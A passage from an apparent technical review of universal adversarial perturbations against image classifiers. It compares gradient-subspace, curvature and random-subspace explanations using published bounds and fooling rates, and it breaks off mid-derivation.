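Cui and colleagues use a matrix closer to $M$, $C=\mathbb{E}[\nabla c\,\nabla c^\top]$, where $\nabla c$ is the unnormalised gradient of the loss $c$. To first order, the top eigenvector $v$ of $C$ is the direction that maximises the average squared change in the loss. It and the next few eigenvectors span the active subspace, a notion from the study of uncertainty in numerical models. Both $v$ and $-v$ maximise the first-order objective but can have quite different effects on the labels, so their algorithm tries both. After each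 step it drops the images it has already fooled, computes new gradients at the perturbed versions of the rest, and steps along the new top eigenvector.

The table gives the perturbations' fooling rates on test images at an ℓ2 norm of 10. The rates for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of clothes, are for a small four-layer network, and those for CIFAR-10 are for VGG-19. Each perturbation was computed from a sample of 100 images for a single class or 200 for all classes, and each rate is an average over ten such samples.

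| Test images | Active subspace | 2016 algorithm | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers only | 98.0% | 91.3% | 3.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all 10 classes | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, cars only | 84.5% | 57.9% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, all 10 classes | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100, dolphins only | 92.1% | 84.3% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

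The comparison with the 2016 algorithm is not quite fair, because Cui and colleagues stopped it after ten iterations to save time. The allowed norm of 10 also looks large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it changes each value of a CIFAR image by 0.18 on average, and on CIFAR-100 even a random vector fools half the images. Still, the advantage over random vectors is large on the other two datasets. It is even larger within a single class, perhaps because images of one class more often respond to the same sign.

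### Spectra at hidden layers and in newer networks

Cui and colleagues also report spectra, but for gradients of the loss with respect to a hidden layer's outputs. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 5%, they count 105, 84, 54 and 36 active directions in layers 4 to 7, respectively. Layer 4 has 8,192 outputs, and the other three layers have 16,384 each.

The counts are somewhat too low for the 95% threshold in the paper's definition. The formula used in practice compares square roots of summed squared singular values, so a tolerance of 5% leaves out nearly 10% of the squared length. In the paper's results for layer 7, 50 directions leave out 6% of the total and 75 leave out 3%, so reaching 95% takes between 50 and 75 directions instead of 36, a small correction compared with 16,384.

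The lengths of the gradients matter more. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits shrinks toward zero as the correct class's score $p_y$ approaches 1. Other things being equal, the gradient for an image with $p_y=0.999$ is 1/500 as long as for one with $p_y=0.5$, and contributes 1/250,000 as much to $C$. If a network classifies most images with high confidence, the few uncertain ones dominate the spectrum, and their gradients can span only a few directions. Using unit gradients or boundary normals avoids this problem.

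A small subspace at a hidden layer also does not imply a small one in pixel space, because the input gradient is $J_i(x)^\top$ times the hidden gradient, by the chain rule, and $J_i(x)$ changes from image to image. The fall from 105 to 36 with depth is also expected in any network, since the loss depends on only ten logits and gradients with respect to the logits span at most ten dimensions. The count probably rises toward the pixels.

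The eigenvalues decayed more slowly for ResNet-110 than for VGG-19, whose decay was nearly exponential. Cui and colleagues suspect that the cause is ResNet-110's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The Jacobian of such a layer is the identity matrix plus another matrix, so it is less likely to have low rank. Despite the slower decay, a single universal perturbation fooled ResNet-110 on 92.8% of images, compared with 80.0% for VGG-19. This comparison is again indirect, because the spectra describe hidden layers and the perturbations act on pixels.

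Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches jointly, also have residual connections. There appear to be very few published spectra, if any, of their boundary normals or input gradients across images. Most published results for recent networks are fooling rates. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) reports rates for the singular-vector attack with 256 images and an ℓ∞ norm of 10/255. The attack fooled two transformers, ViT base and DeiT base, on 26.0% and 31.1% of images. These rates fall within the range for convolutional networks, which ran from 13.5% for EfficientNetB3 to 50.1% for ResNet101. A low rate could mean that the normals are less aligned or that the boundaries are further away.

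Their own version of the attack changes only 5% of the pixels, by as much as the full pixel range, and fools ViT base on 52.5% of images and DeiT base on 43.4%. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm almost six times larger. For ViT base, the changed pixels form a rough grid along the borders between patches, so the shared direction for this model seems to come from how it divides its input into patches.

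### A basis for each image

The smallest subspace in this literature has seven dimensions out of 784 and differs from image to image. Johnson and Rim (2026) computed it in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* for a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits with 99.48% accuracy.

Their method applies to networks whose only nonlinear operation is the ReLU, which sets the negative entries of a vector to zero. Let $v$ be the unit vector along the negative part of $z$. Then

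$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^\top)z .$$

For example, $z=(2,-3,-4)$ has the negative part $(0,-3,-4)$, so $v=(0,-0.6,-0.8)$ and $v\cdot z=5$. Subtracting $5v$ from $z$ leaves $(2,0,0)$. (The related matrix $I-2vv^\top$, known as a Householder reflection, turns $z$ into its absolute value.) Replacing the ReLU in every layer by such a matrix turns the network into a product that one can multiply out. One term contains none of the vectors $v$ and is the same for every image. The others add up to a matrix whose rank is at most the number of ReLU layers. In pixel space, the vectors

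$$\psi_\ell=W_1^\top W_2^\top\cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell$$

span its row space, where $W_\ell$ is the weight matrix of layer $\ell$. The network has three ReLU layers, and rewriting its two pooling layers in terms of ReLUs adds four more, which makes seven. No step requires a derivative with respect to the input.

Johnson and Rim then attacked the network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of test images. When they removed from each perturbation its component in the seven-dimensional span for that image, the success rate fell to 9.20%. When they instead removed the component in a random seven-dimensional subspace, the median success rate over five trials was 25.42%.

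In the control, removing seven random directions undid about 9% of the successful attacks, although these directions contain on average only 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length. Many of the adversarial images must therefore lie only just across the boundary, though clipping the pixel values may also have contributed. For such images, removing a fairly small component is enough to restore the correct label, so the drop of two thirds does not mean that the basis contains two thirds of the squared length. The basis vectors are rather weak attack directions. Steps of up to 30% of the image's norm along single basis vectors, in both directions, caused 7.79% of images to be misclassified, compared with 1.88% for random vectors and 28.01% for AutoAttack at a third of that length.

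Johnson and Rim recompute the basis for each image, so their result concerns structure at a single input, as $R_J(x)$ does (at most 10 here), and is not evidence about $R_{\text{grad}}$. The weight matrices in $\psi_\ell$ are the same for all images, so the bases may well overlap across images. Testing this would require stacking the bases from many images and computing the singular values of the combined matrix. The experiment also covers only MNIST, and Johnson and Rim make no claim about higher-resolution images.

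### From decay to rank

Of the experiments above, only the one on CaffeNet examines the spectrum of boundary normals in pixel space, and the curve it produced decays quickly. Such a curve can still have a very long tail. If the eigenvalues of $M$ fell as $\lambda_i\propto 1/i$ in 150,528 dimensions, the hundredth singular value would be a tenth of the first, and the participation ratio would be about 95. But the top hundred directions would contain only 41.5% of the squared length, and it would take about 80,600 to contain 95%. On a plot of singular values, this tail would look like a low floor, and a reader could easily mistake the spectrum for one of rank 100. $d'$ could therefore be either 100 or over half of $d$, depending on how much of the normals' squared length one wants to capture.

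The measurable rank cannot exceed the number of images, and a small sample can also inflate the share of the normals' squared length that the top singular vectors capture. With 100 images, the top 100 singular vectors span all the normals, even if the normals are random. With 1,000 random normals in 150,528 dimensions, the top 100 capture 10% to 12% of the squared length in the sample, but only 0.07% of a new normal's. A captured share therefore means little unless it is measured on images outside the sample. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested on new images, but they measured fooling rather than captured share.

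Dohmatob and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whether the top eigenvector of a sample approximates the true one. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that larger batches of images barely changed their fooling rate, which suggests that the estimate of the top direction is adequate. Lower directions, such as the hundredth, may be less reliable. Where neighbouring singular values lie close together, sampling noise mixes their singular vectors, so a second sample may give quite different ones.

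The same network can have universal perturbations that point in different directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet, each using a different ordering of the training images. After scaling to unit length, no two had an inner product above 0.1. Five random unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space would have all ten pairwise inner products within ±0.1 only about 2% of the time, whereas in 1,000 dimensions they nearly always would. The perturbations may therefore come from a space of more than 100 dimensions, although they are not random draws.

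They do not have to lie in the gradient subspace either. For a linear classifier, $N_\perp$ is about 1,500 at $\alpha=0.026$, and each of these perturbations works equally well for every image on the same side of the decision boundary and at the same distance from it.

There do seem to be many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained another network, VGG-F, for five more passes over the data, with one of ten universal perturbations added to about half of the images. A newly computed universal perturbation then fooled 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7% before the retraining. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations for the retrained network, the fooling rate was 80.0%.

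## When a shared subspace is enough to fool most images

The CaffeNet spectrum doesn't show how much of the boundary normals its leading directions contain. Dohmatob and colleagues worked out how large a share guarantees that an attacker confined to the subspace can fool the classifier on most images. Their theory covers two-class classifiers, where the sign of a single score $f(x)$ gives the class. The attacker starts from a positive score and tries to bring it down to zero.

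### Viable subspaces

Let $V$ be a subspace and $Z(x)=\|\Pi_V u(x)\|$ the length of the unit gradient's projection onto it. $Z(x)$ is also the largest cosine that any direction in $V$ has with the gradient at $x$. Dohmatob and colleagues call $V$ adversarially viable if $Z$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ at all but a share $\varphi$ of inputs (they write $\alpha$ and $\delta$). Their eigen-subspace theorem concerns the top $k$ eigenvectors of $M$, with captured share $s$. For any $\tau<\sqrt s$, these eigenvectors span a viable subspace with

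$$\varphi\le\frac{1-s}{1-\tau^2}.$$

The bound follows from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with average $a$ can exceed $c$ on at most a share $a/c$ of inputs. The average of $Z^2$ over inputs is $s$, by the definition of the captured share, so $1-Z^2$ averages $1-s$ and is never negative. An input fails the threshold when $Z<\tau$, which is the same as $1-Z^2>1-\tau^2$, so the inequality applies with $a=1-s$ and $c=1-\tau^2$.

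With $s=0.9$ and $\tau=0.5$, at most 13.3% of inputs fail. With $s=0.5$ and the same threshold, the bound is 66.7%, which is nearly useless, but no tighter bound follows from $s$ alone. If a third of the gradients lie entirely in $V$ and the others have just under a quarter of their squared length there, then $s$ is about 0.5 and two thirds of the inputs fail. If every gradient has exactly half its squared length in $V$, $s$ is also 0.5 but none fail.

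The $s$ in the theorem must be computed from the uncentred matrix $M$. Centring can understate $s$, and it can also overstate it because software often rescales the centred eigenvalues to add up to 1 and reports the result as "explained variance". Suppose the gradient is $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ at half the inputs and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ at the rest, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors. After centring, $b$ explains 100% of the variance, although it accounts for only half of each original gradient's squared length.

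### From viability to a fooling rate

A high cosine with the gradient is not enough if the boundary is far away or the gradient changes along the way. Dohmatob and colleagues estimate the distance to the boundary, $\rho$, by the margin $\mu(x)=f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, a first-order approximation that is exact for a linear classifier. They also assume that the gradient has length at least $b$ for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, and that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

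Suppose the attacker moves a distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$ to $x'$, directly against the projection of the gradient onto $V$. If $p$ is the length of that projection, then

$$f(x')\le f(x)-p\,\varepsilon+\tfrac12L\varepsilon^2 .$$

Viability and gradient strength together give $p\ge\tau b$ at all but a share $\varphi+\gamma$ of inputs. For budgets up to $\tau b/L$, the last term can then cancel at most half of the decrease, so the score falls by at least $p\varepsilon/2$. This is enough to reach zero if the margin is at most $\tau\varepsilon/2$. The fooling rate of $V$, meaning the share of inputs that some perturbation in $V$ within the budget can fool, therefore satisfies

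$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Pr\!\left(\mu(x)\le\tau\varepsilon/2\right)-\varphi-\gamma .$$

A second version of the bound assumes that the gradient changes by at most $\theta$ within some radius, and replaces $\tau/2$ with $\tau-\theta/b$, which is close to $\tau$ when the gradient is nearly constant. In that case, if 95% of inputs have a margin within half the budget, the subspace with $s=0.9$ and $\tau=0.5$ is guaranteed to fool the model on at least 81.7% of inputs.

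With a large budget, $\tau$ can be small. At CaffeNet's distance-to-budget ratio of about 0.026, a flat boundary requires a cosine of only 0.026, and $\varphi$ is almost exactly $1-s$. The guaranteed fooling rate is therefore about $s$. A subspace that captures more than half of the gradients' squared length is enough to fool most images. The true rate may be much higher, because a gradient needs only 0.07% of its squared length in $V$ to pass the threshold. With a threshold this low, even a random subspace can be viable.

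The smoothness conditions are harder to establish for real networks. Dohmatob and colleagues prove them for wide ReLU networks with random hidden weights, and for two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime, where training barely moves the weights. They say they cannot yet extend the theory to fully trained networks. They also prove an upper bound for convex $f$. If $V$ contains at most a fraction $\tilde\tau$ of the length of every gradient, its fooling rate is at most $\Pr(\mu\le\tilde\tau\varepsilon)$, so an attacker needs a subspace aligned with the gradients to fool such a classifier on most images.

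### Tests on synthetic data and MNIST

Dohmatob and colleagues tested single directions on three networks. Two were two-layer ReLU networks with 784 Gaussian inputs and 100 hidden units, one with only random weights and the other with a trained output layer. The third was LeNet, a small convolutional network, fully trained to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 8 apart. For each network, they computed gradients at 1,000 examples and used the top eigenvector as a universal perturbation on separate test examples. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate rose steeply with the perturbation budget and stayed above the theoretical bound. They report similar agreement with the theory for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

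For trained networks, the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the bound with $\theta=0$ and an infinite radius, which is strictly correct only if the gradient is constant. LeNet's gradient varies, so its theoretical curve is an estimate that happened to fall below the measured rates. Dohmatob and colleagues also acknowledge that the bounds may be too conservative to predict the fooling rate.

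The network with random weights shows that gradients can share a direction without training. Its score is $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$, and its gradient is the sum of $a_jw_j$ over the hidden units that are active at $x$. Each unit is active on half of all Gaussian inputs, so every gradient contains the fixed part $\tfrac12\sum_j a_jw_j$ plus a part that varies with $x$. The two parts are about equally long because the weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. The direction of the fixed part therefore captures about half of the squared length, with $\tau$ around 0.7, and centring the gradients would remove this part.

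### Regions of finite volume

The 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues also contains a theorem that needs no alignment with gradients at all. It extends their result about a ball to any compact region, meaning one that is bounded and includes its edge. Suppose that one class occupies such a region, that inputs are uniformly distributed in it, and that $R$ is the radius of a ball of equal volume. Then some direction $v$ has a fooling rate of at least

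$$1-e^{-d\varepsilon^2/(32R^2)} .$$

For $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=R/10$, this is 62%, compared with the 97.8% that they prove for the ball itself.

When a perturbation shifts the whole region, only the inputs in the overlap between the region and its shifted copy keep their class. By a classical rearrangement inequality, a ball has the largest overlap on average of all regions with the same volume, and even a ball overlaps little with its shifted copy in high dimensions. The attacker can therefore pick a direction at random and expect it to work.

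Real images are not uniformly distributed over a class region, though Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that a density bounded away from zero would be enough. Compactness is also a problem because some regions, such as those of a linear classifier, are unbounded. Restricting them to the valid pixel range makes them compact, but then any perturbation that leaves the range counts as a change of class. If $d=3{,}072$ and pixel values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, a random perturbation of length 1 pushes about 44 values out of range, so nearly every input leaves the region whether or not the classifier would change its label.

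The CaffeNet experiment also contradicts the idea that any direction works, since a random vector fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation. Dohmatob and colleagues left the theorem out of the version they published in 2023, except for a remark in the conclusion.

### One vector for each image, or one for all

When the fooling rate of a subspace $V$ is measured, the attacker can pick a new vector in $V$ for every image, whereas a universal perturbation has to be a single vector. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) expresses this difference through adversarial sets. An image's adversarial set contains all perturbations within the budget that fool the network on that image. A viable subspace only requires each image's set to contain a vector in $V$, while a universal perturbation requires the sets of most images to have a perturbation in common.

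In one example, 100 equally large groups of images lie at distance 1 from flat boundaries, and each group has its own boundary normal. If the 100 normals are perpendicular to each other, they span a subspace $V$ with $s=1$, and for each image, $V$ contains a vector of length 1 that fools it. A single vector that fools every image needs a component of at least 1 along each normal, so its length must be at least 10. If the normals are reversed for half the images in each group, $M$ and the fooling rate of $V$ stay the same, but no single vector of any length can fool more than half the images.

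CaffeNet's budget was about 39 times the typical boundary distance. If all signs agree, that budget would allow a universal perturbation even with about 1,500 perpendicular normals. The existence of a universal perturbation is therefore only weak evidence that the gradient subspace is small.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, prove a general result for flat boundaries. They scale the boundary distance to 1 and assume that a $k$-dimensional subspace contains at least a fraction $1-\xi$ of the length of almost every normal. Then there is a vector $v$ of length at most

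$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,k}}{\varphi\,(1-\xi)}$$

such that, for at least $1-\varphi$ of the images, either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label. The proof picks a random vector in the subspace. Its component along any one normal is typically about $1/\sqrt k$ of its length, so its length has to grow as $\sqrt k$. For $k=100$, $\xi=0$ and a target of 80%, the formula gives 82 boundary distances, though a direct calculation gives about 40.

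The theorem allows either sign because a flat boundary lies on only one side of the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound large. They conclude that flat boundaries only partly explain universal perturbations.

### Boundaries that curve towards the data

Their alternative explanation is curvature. A boundary has positive curvature along a direction if it bends towards the image, as the surface of a sphere does around a point inside it. Moving the image sideways along that direction then brings it closer to the boundary, and moving it the opposite way works equally well. If many images have positive curvature along the same directions, one vector can fool most of them even if the boundary normals near them have nothing in common.

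To make this precise, let $r$ be the shortest perturbation that takes the image to the boundary, with length 1 as before, and let $F$ be the new class's score minus the old one's. The curved model approximates $F$ near the boundary point by a quadratic function and assumes that the label changes wherever that function is at least zero. Let $S$ be a $k$-dimensional subspace. The theorem requires that, for almost every image and for all but a share $\beta$ of unit vectors $v$ in $S$, the quadratic term is at least $\kappa$ times the squared distance from the boundary point in every direction of the plane through $r$ and $v$, after division by the gradient's length. A perturbation $tv$ then succeeds if

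$$\kappa t^2+\kappa-1+(1-2\kappa)\,t\,(v\cdot r)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

When $v$ is perpendicular to $r$, the last term vanishes and any $t$ above $1/\sqrt\kappa$ is enough, with either sign. When $v$ points partly away from the boundary, the step has to be longer. Random vectors in $S$ rarely point far in any one direction, so the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation that fools at least $1-\varphi-\beta$ of the images with length at most

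$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\varphi)}{k}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa},$$

where the proof needs $\kappa\le1$. Unlike the bound for flat boundaries, this one shrinks as $k$ grows. Take $\kappa=0.01$ and $\varphi=0.1$ for illustration. The curved bound is 34.5 boundary distances for $k=100$ and 17.7 for $k=1{,}000$, while the flat bound rises from 165 to 521.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace in a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the matrices of second derivatives, restricted to directions along the boundary, over boundary points near 100 training images, and took the leading eigenvectors. When they kept few enough eigenvectors, the average curvature in their span was also clearly positive at 1,000 validation images. Random vectors from the span fooled nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool most of them.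 The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to achieve a comparable result. Random vectors of the same length from the span of the leading singular vectors of the normals fooled fewer images.

For both LeNet and CaffeNet, cross-sections through the normal and the universal perturbation show the boundary curving strongly towards the image. Along random directions, the boundary is nearly flat. This is good evidence that universal perturbations are linked to curvature, because the 2016 algorithm that produced them makes no use of it. The subspaces also overlap between networks. VGG-16's boundary is positively curved along directions from CaffeNet's subspace in most cases.

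The measurements don't fully verify the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a minimum curvature along most directions for almost every image, but the LeNet experiment measured average curvature, and only along the boundary. Second derivatives also pose a problem. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Their curvature comes from the changes in slope where linear pieces meet, and it can be measured only over finite distances.

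### Testing the two explanations

The clearest way to tell whether flat or curved boundaries are responsible is to reverse the sign of the perturbation. If flat boundaries share a normal direction, the reversed perturbation should fail on the images the original fooled, at least when there are only two classes. If curvature is responsible, both signs should fool many of the same images. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that both signs work. They computed the average curvature of the boundary between one class and all the others, then moved images along the most positively curved direction. With either sign, the target class's score overtook the others on most images. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding or subtracting one faint diamond pattern caused images of other classes to be classified as "frog". Negatively curved directions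 pushed images out of the class, and flat directions had little effect.

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) treats curvature as the better explanation of universal perturbations. The evidence supports this for the networks tested, but the direct comparison with the subspace of normals comes from one small network. That comparison is also somewhat biased against the subspace, because a random vector in it has the wrong sign for half the images on average.

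Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature conditions are hard to check because they refer to each image's nearest boundary point, and that the earlier theory guarantees a universal perturbation only within a subspace aligned with the gradients. The second objection applies to the theorem about flat boundaries but not to the one about curved boundaries, which makes no assumption about the directions of the normals.

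Both accounts can be true of the same network. Viability concerns first derivatives and shared curvature concerns second derivatives, and neither implies the other. A linear classifier has one gradient direction and no curvature, while a sphere seen from inside has positive curvature everywhere and no small gradient subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues' bound allows for the worst case, in which the boundary bends away from the image. If the boundary bends towards the image, the attacker does better than the bound.

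The two kinds of shared direction may have a common cause. If $f(x)=g(Ax)$, the matrix of second derivatives is $A^\top(\nabla^2g)A$, so the curved directions lie in the span of the rows of $A$, just as the gradients do. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes both kinds of direction as shared across images in trained networks, and reports that most of a universal perturbation's squared length lies in the subspace of high curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the curvature subspaces of two networks by measuring the angles between them. Measuring the angles between one network's curvature subspace and its gradient subspace would show how closely the two coincide.

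## Perturbations confined to a random subspace

Suppose an attacker can perturb an image only within a $k$-dimensional subspace $V$ drawn uniformly at random. Because $V$ is drawn independently of the classifier, it has no special relation to the classifier's gradients or to the curvature of its decision boundaries. Attacks restricted to $V$ can still be surprisingly effective, so any claim that a particular subspace is suited to attacking a classifier has to be tested against this baseline.

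### The cost of giving up dimensions

Take a flat boundary at distance $\rho$ from the image, with unit normal $u$. The largest cosine that any direction in $V$ has with $u$ is $\|\Pi_Vu\|$, the length of the normal's projection, so the shortest successful perturbation in $V$ has length

$$\rho_V=\frac{\rho}{\|\Pi_Vu\|}.$$

The argument that gave $q/d$ for a gradient estimated along $q$ random directions applies here too, so

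$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Pi_Vu\|^2=\frac kd\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_V\approx\rho\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

On CIFAR-10, with $d=3{,}072$ and $k=30$, the attacker needs a perturbation of length about $10.1\rho$. For a 224×224 colour image, using 1,500 of the 150,528 dimensions gives almost the same factor, 10.0, since only the ratio $d/k$ matters. Giving up 99% of the dimensions therefore makes the required perturbation ten times as long, which may still be hard to see if $\rho$ is small enough.

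The projected length varies between subspaces by about 13% either way for $k=30$ and 2% for $k=1{,}500$. It varies much more for a single random direction, where the median distance to the boundary is about $1.5\sqrt d\,\rho$ but the distance exceeds $10\sqrt d\,\rho$ for about 8% of directions.

Dohmatob and colleagues state the same fact as a lemma about viable subspaces. For any $t$ between 0 and $\sqrt{k/d}$, a uniformly random subspace is viable with

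$$\tau=\sqrt{k/d}-t\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varphi=2e^{-t^2d/2}.$$

For $d=150{,}528$, $k=1{,}500$ and $t=0.01$, at all but 0.1% of inputs the subspace contains a direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.09. The 0.1% is an average over both inputs and draws of the subspace. The captured share is on average only $k/d$, or 1%, and the eigen-subspace theorem would allow about 99% of inputs to fail. The lemma gives a much stronger guarantee because it uses the random orientation of $V$, which makes a projection much shorter than average very unlikely at any given input.

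If $k$ is about $\sqrt d$, the required budget is about $d^{1/4}\rho$. For the same image size, that means 388 dimensions and a budget of about $20\rho$. Dohmatob and colleagues also ran one-step gradient attacks inside random subspaces, on the same three networks they used to test single directions. The fooling rates exceeded their theoretical bound at every subspace dimension they tried.

### Semi-random noise

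Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already derived the law in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), with explicit error bounds that also cover curved boundaries. They call the setting semi-random noise because the subspace is random but the perturbation within it is worst-case. For $k=1$ it is ordinary random noise, up to a choice of sign, and for $k=d$ it is an unrestricted attack.

Their theorem for linear scores covers $K$ classes. For any chosen $\nu>0$,

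$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac dk}\,\rho\ \le\ \rho_V\ \le\ \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac dk}\,\rho$$

with probability at least $1-2(K+1)\nu$, where

$$\zeta_1=\left(1+2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\nu)}{k}}+\tfrac{2\ln(1/\nu)}{k}\right)^{-1},\qquad \zeta_2=\left(\max\left\{\tfrac1e\,\nu^{2/k},\ 1-\sqrt{2(1-\nu^{2/k})}\right\}\right)^{-1}.$$

Both factors approach 1 as $k$ grows, and neither depends on $d$. The number of classes matters because the nearest class in $V$ may not be the nearest class overall. The upper bound holds if the projection is good for the class that is nearest overall, but the lower bound requires that no other class be unexpectedly close within $V$.

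With 1,000 classes, $\nu$ must be very small for the guarantee to be informative. At $\nu=10^{-5}$ it holds with probability 98%, and for a subspace of 1,500 out of 150,528 dimensions it places $\rho_V$ between $9.2\rho$ and $11.0\rho$. With ten classes, a subspace of 30 out of 3,072 dimensions and $\nu=0.001$, the probability is also 98%, but the range is much wider, from $6.5\rho$ to $21\rho$.

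Curvature matters more for an attack confined to a subspace than for an unrestricted one. An attacker confined to $V$ travels about $\rho\sqrt{d/k}$, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. If the boundary curves away with radius $R$, it recedes by about $h^2/(2R)$ over a parallel distance $h$, so here it recedes by about $\rho^2d/(2kR)$. This is small compared with $\rho$ only if $R$ is much larger than $\rho\,d/(2k)$.

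Fawzi and colleagues define $R$ through balls that touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. At each boundary point they take the largest such ball on each side, and $R$ is the smallest radius that occurs anywhere on the boundary between two classes. The theorem requires

$$R\ \ge\ 5\,\zeta_2\,\rho\,\frac dk ,$$

with $\rho$ measured to that pair's own boundary. The attacker then needs between $0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}$ and $1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}$ times $\rho\sqrt{d/k}$, with probability at least $1-4(K+2)\nu$. The condition leaves out classes too far away to matter. It also treats the boundaries pair by pair, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

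For $d/k=100$ and $\zeta_2$ near 1, the theorem requires a radius of at least 500 boundary distances. Some lower bound on the radius is unavoidable. If the other class is a ball and the image lies outside it, a typical random subspace with $d/k=100$ misses the ball when the ball's radius is below about $198\rho$, so no perturbation in that subspace can reach the other class, however large it is. For a single random direction in 150,528 dimensions, the theorem would require a radius of more than 750,000 boundary distances.

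### Agreement with trained networks

To test the law, Fawzi and colleagues drew a new random subspace for each of 1,000 images and searched it for the shortest perturbation, with a method similar to DeepFool. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ratio of $\rho_V$ to $\rho\sqrt{d/k}$. If the law holds, the ratio should be close to 1.

| Network | $k/d=1/4$ | $1/16$ | $1/64$ | $1/100$ |
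|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is very good, and a flat boundary would produce even the large spread for MNIST. One hundredth of 784 dimensions is about 8, so for a flat boundary between two classes the ratio would have a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.33. For VGG-19, the same calculation gives 1.00 ± 0.02, so the measured distances are slightly longer and more varied than they would be for a flat boundary. Mild curvature or the approximate search could explain the 4% discrepancy.

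These results do not show that the networks satisfy the theorem's curvature condition. Fawzi and colleagues found $R$ too hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they plotted cross-sections of the boundary, each in the plane spanned by the shortest perturbation and a random direction. The boundary looked nearly flat there, except where two boundaries met. But $R$ is a worst case over all boundary points and directions, and a boundary made of flat pieces, as in a ReLU network, has $R=0$ wherever two pieces meet at an angle. The strongly curved directions associated with universal perturbations would also make $R$ small. Presumably the law holds anyway because any small set of special directions has only a small component in a random subspace.

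Fawzi and colleagues also tried a subspace that was only roughly random, made up of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. Its $d/k$ was about 228, for which the law predicts a perturbation 15 times as long as the shortest one. The best combination changed the predicted class of an ImageNet photograph and was invisible to the eye.

### Success rates under different norms

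The law described so far concerns the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) instead fixed a perturbation budget in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm and measured how often an attack succeeded. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST (about 99% accuracy), a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 (about 92%) and a ResNet50 on ImageNet (about 73%).

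In most of their experiments, Godfrey and colleagues defined the subspace by letting the attacker change only $k$ randomly chosen pixel values, with a new set for every image. They drew uniformly random subspaces only for MNIST under the ℓ2 norm, where the results were similar. They attacked with 16 steps of projected gradient descent and scaled the step size with the perturbation budget, because they found that common step sizes could leave part of the budget unused. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tried 32 budgets and 32 values of $k$. On ImageNet, they tried eight of each, using 10,000 validation images.

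The success rate here is the share of images that the network misclassifies after the attack, including images it already got wrong, so on ImageNet it is about 27% with a perturbation budget of zero. For a given budget, the success rate fell substantially only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the pixel values.

The curves of success against budget for different $k$ had nearly the same shape and differed by a horizontal stretch. For an ℓp budget with $p>1$, success was to a good approximation a function of the single quantity

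$$\varepsilon\left(\frac kd\right)^{1/q},\qquad\text{where}\quad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Under the ℓ2 norm, $q=2$, which gives the $\sqrt{d/k}$ law again. Under the ℓ∞ norm, $q=1$, so an attacker who can change only 1% of the pixel values needs 100 times the budget, compared with 10 times under ℓ2.

A linear classifier with gradient $w$ shows where the exponent comes from. If the attacker may change only the pixel values in a set $S$, the most she can change the score with an ℓp budget $\varepsilon$ is

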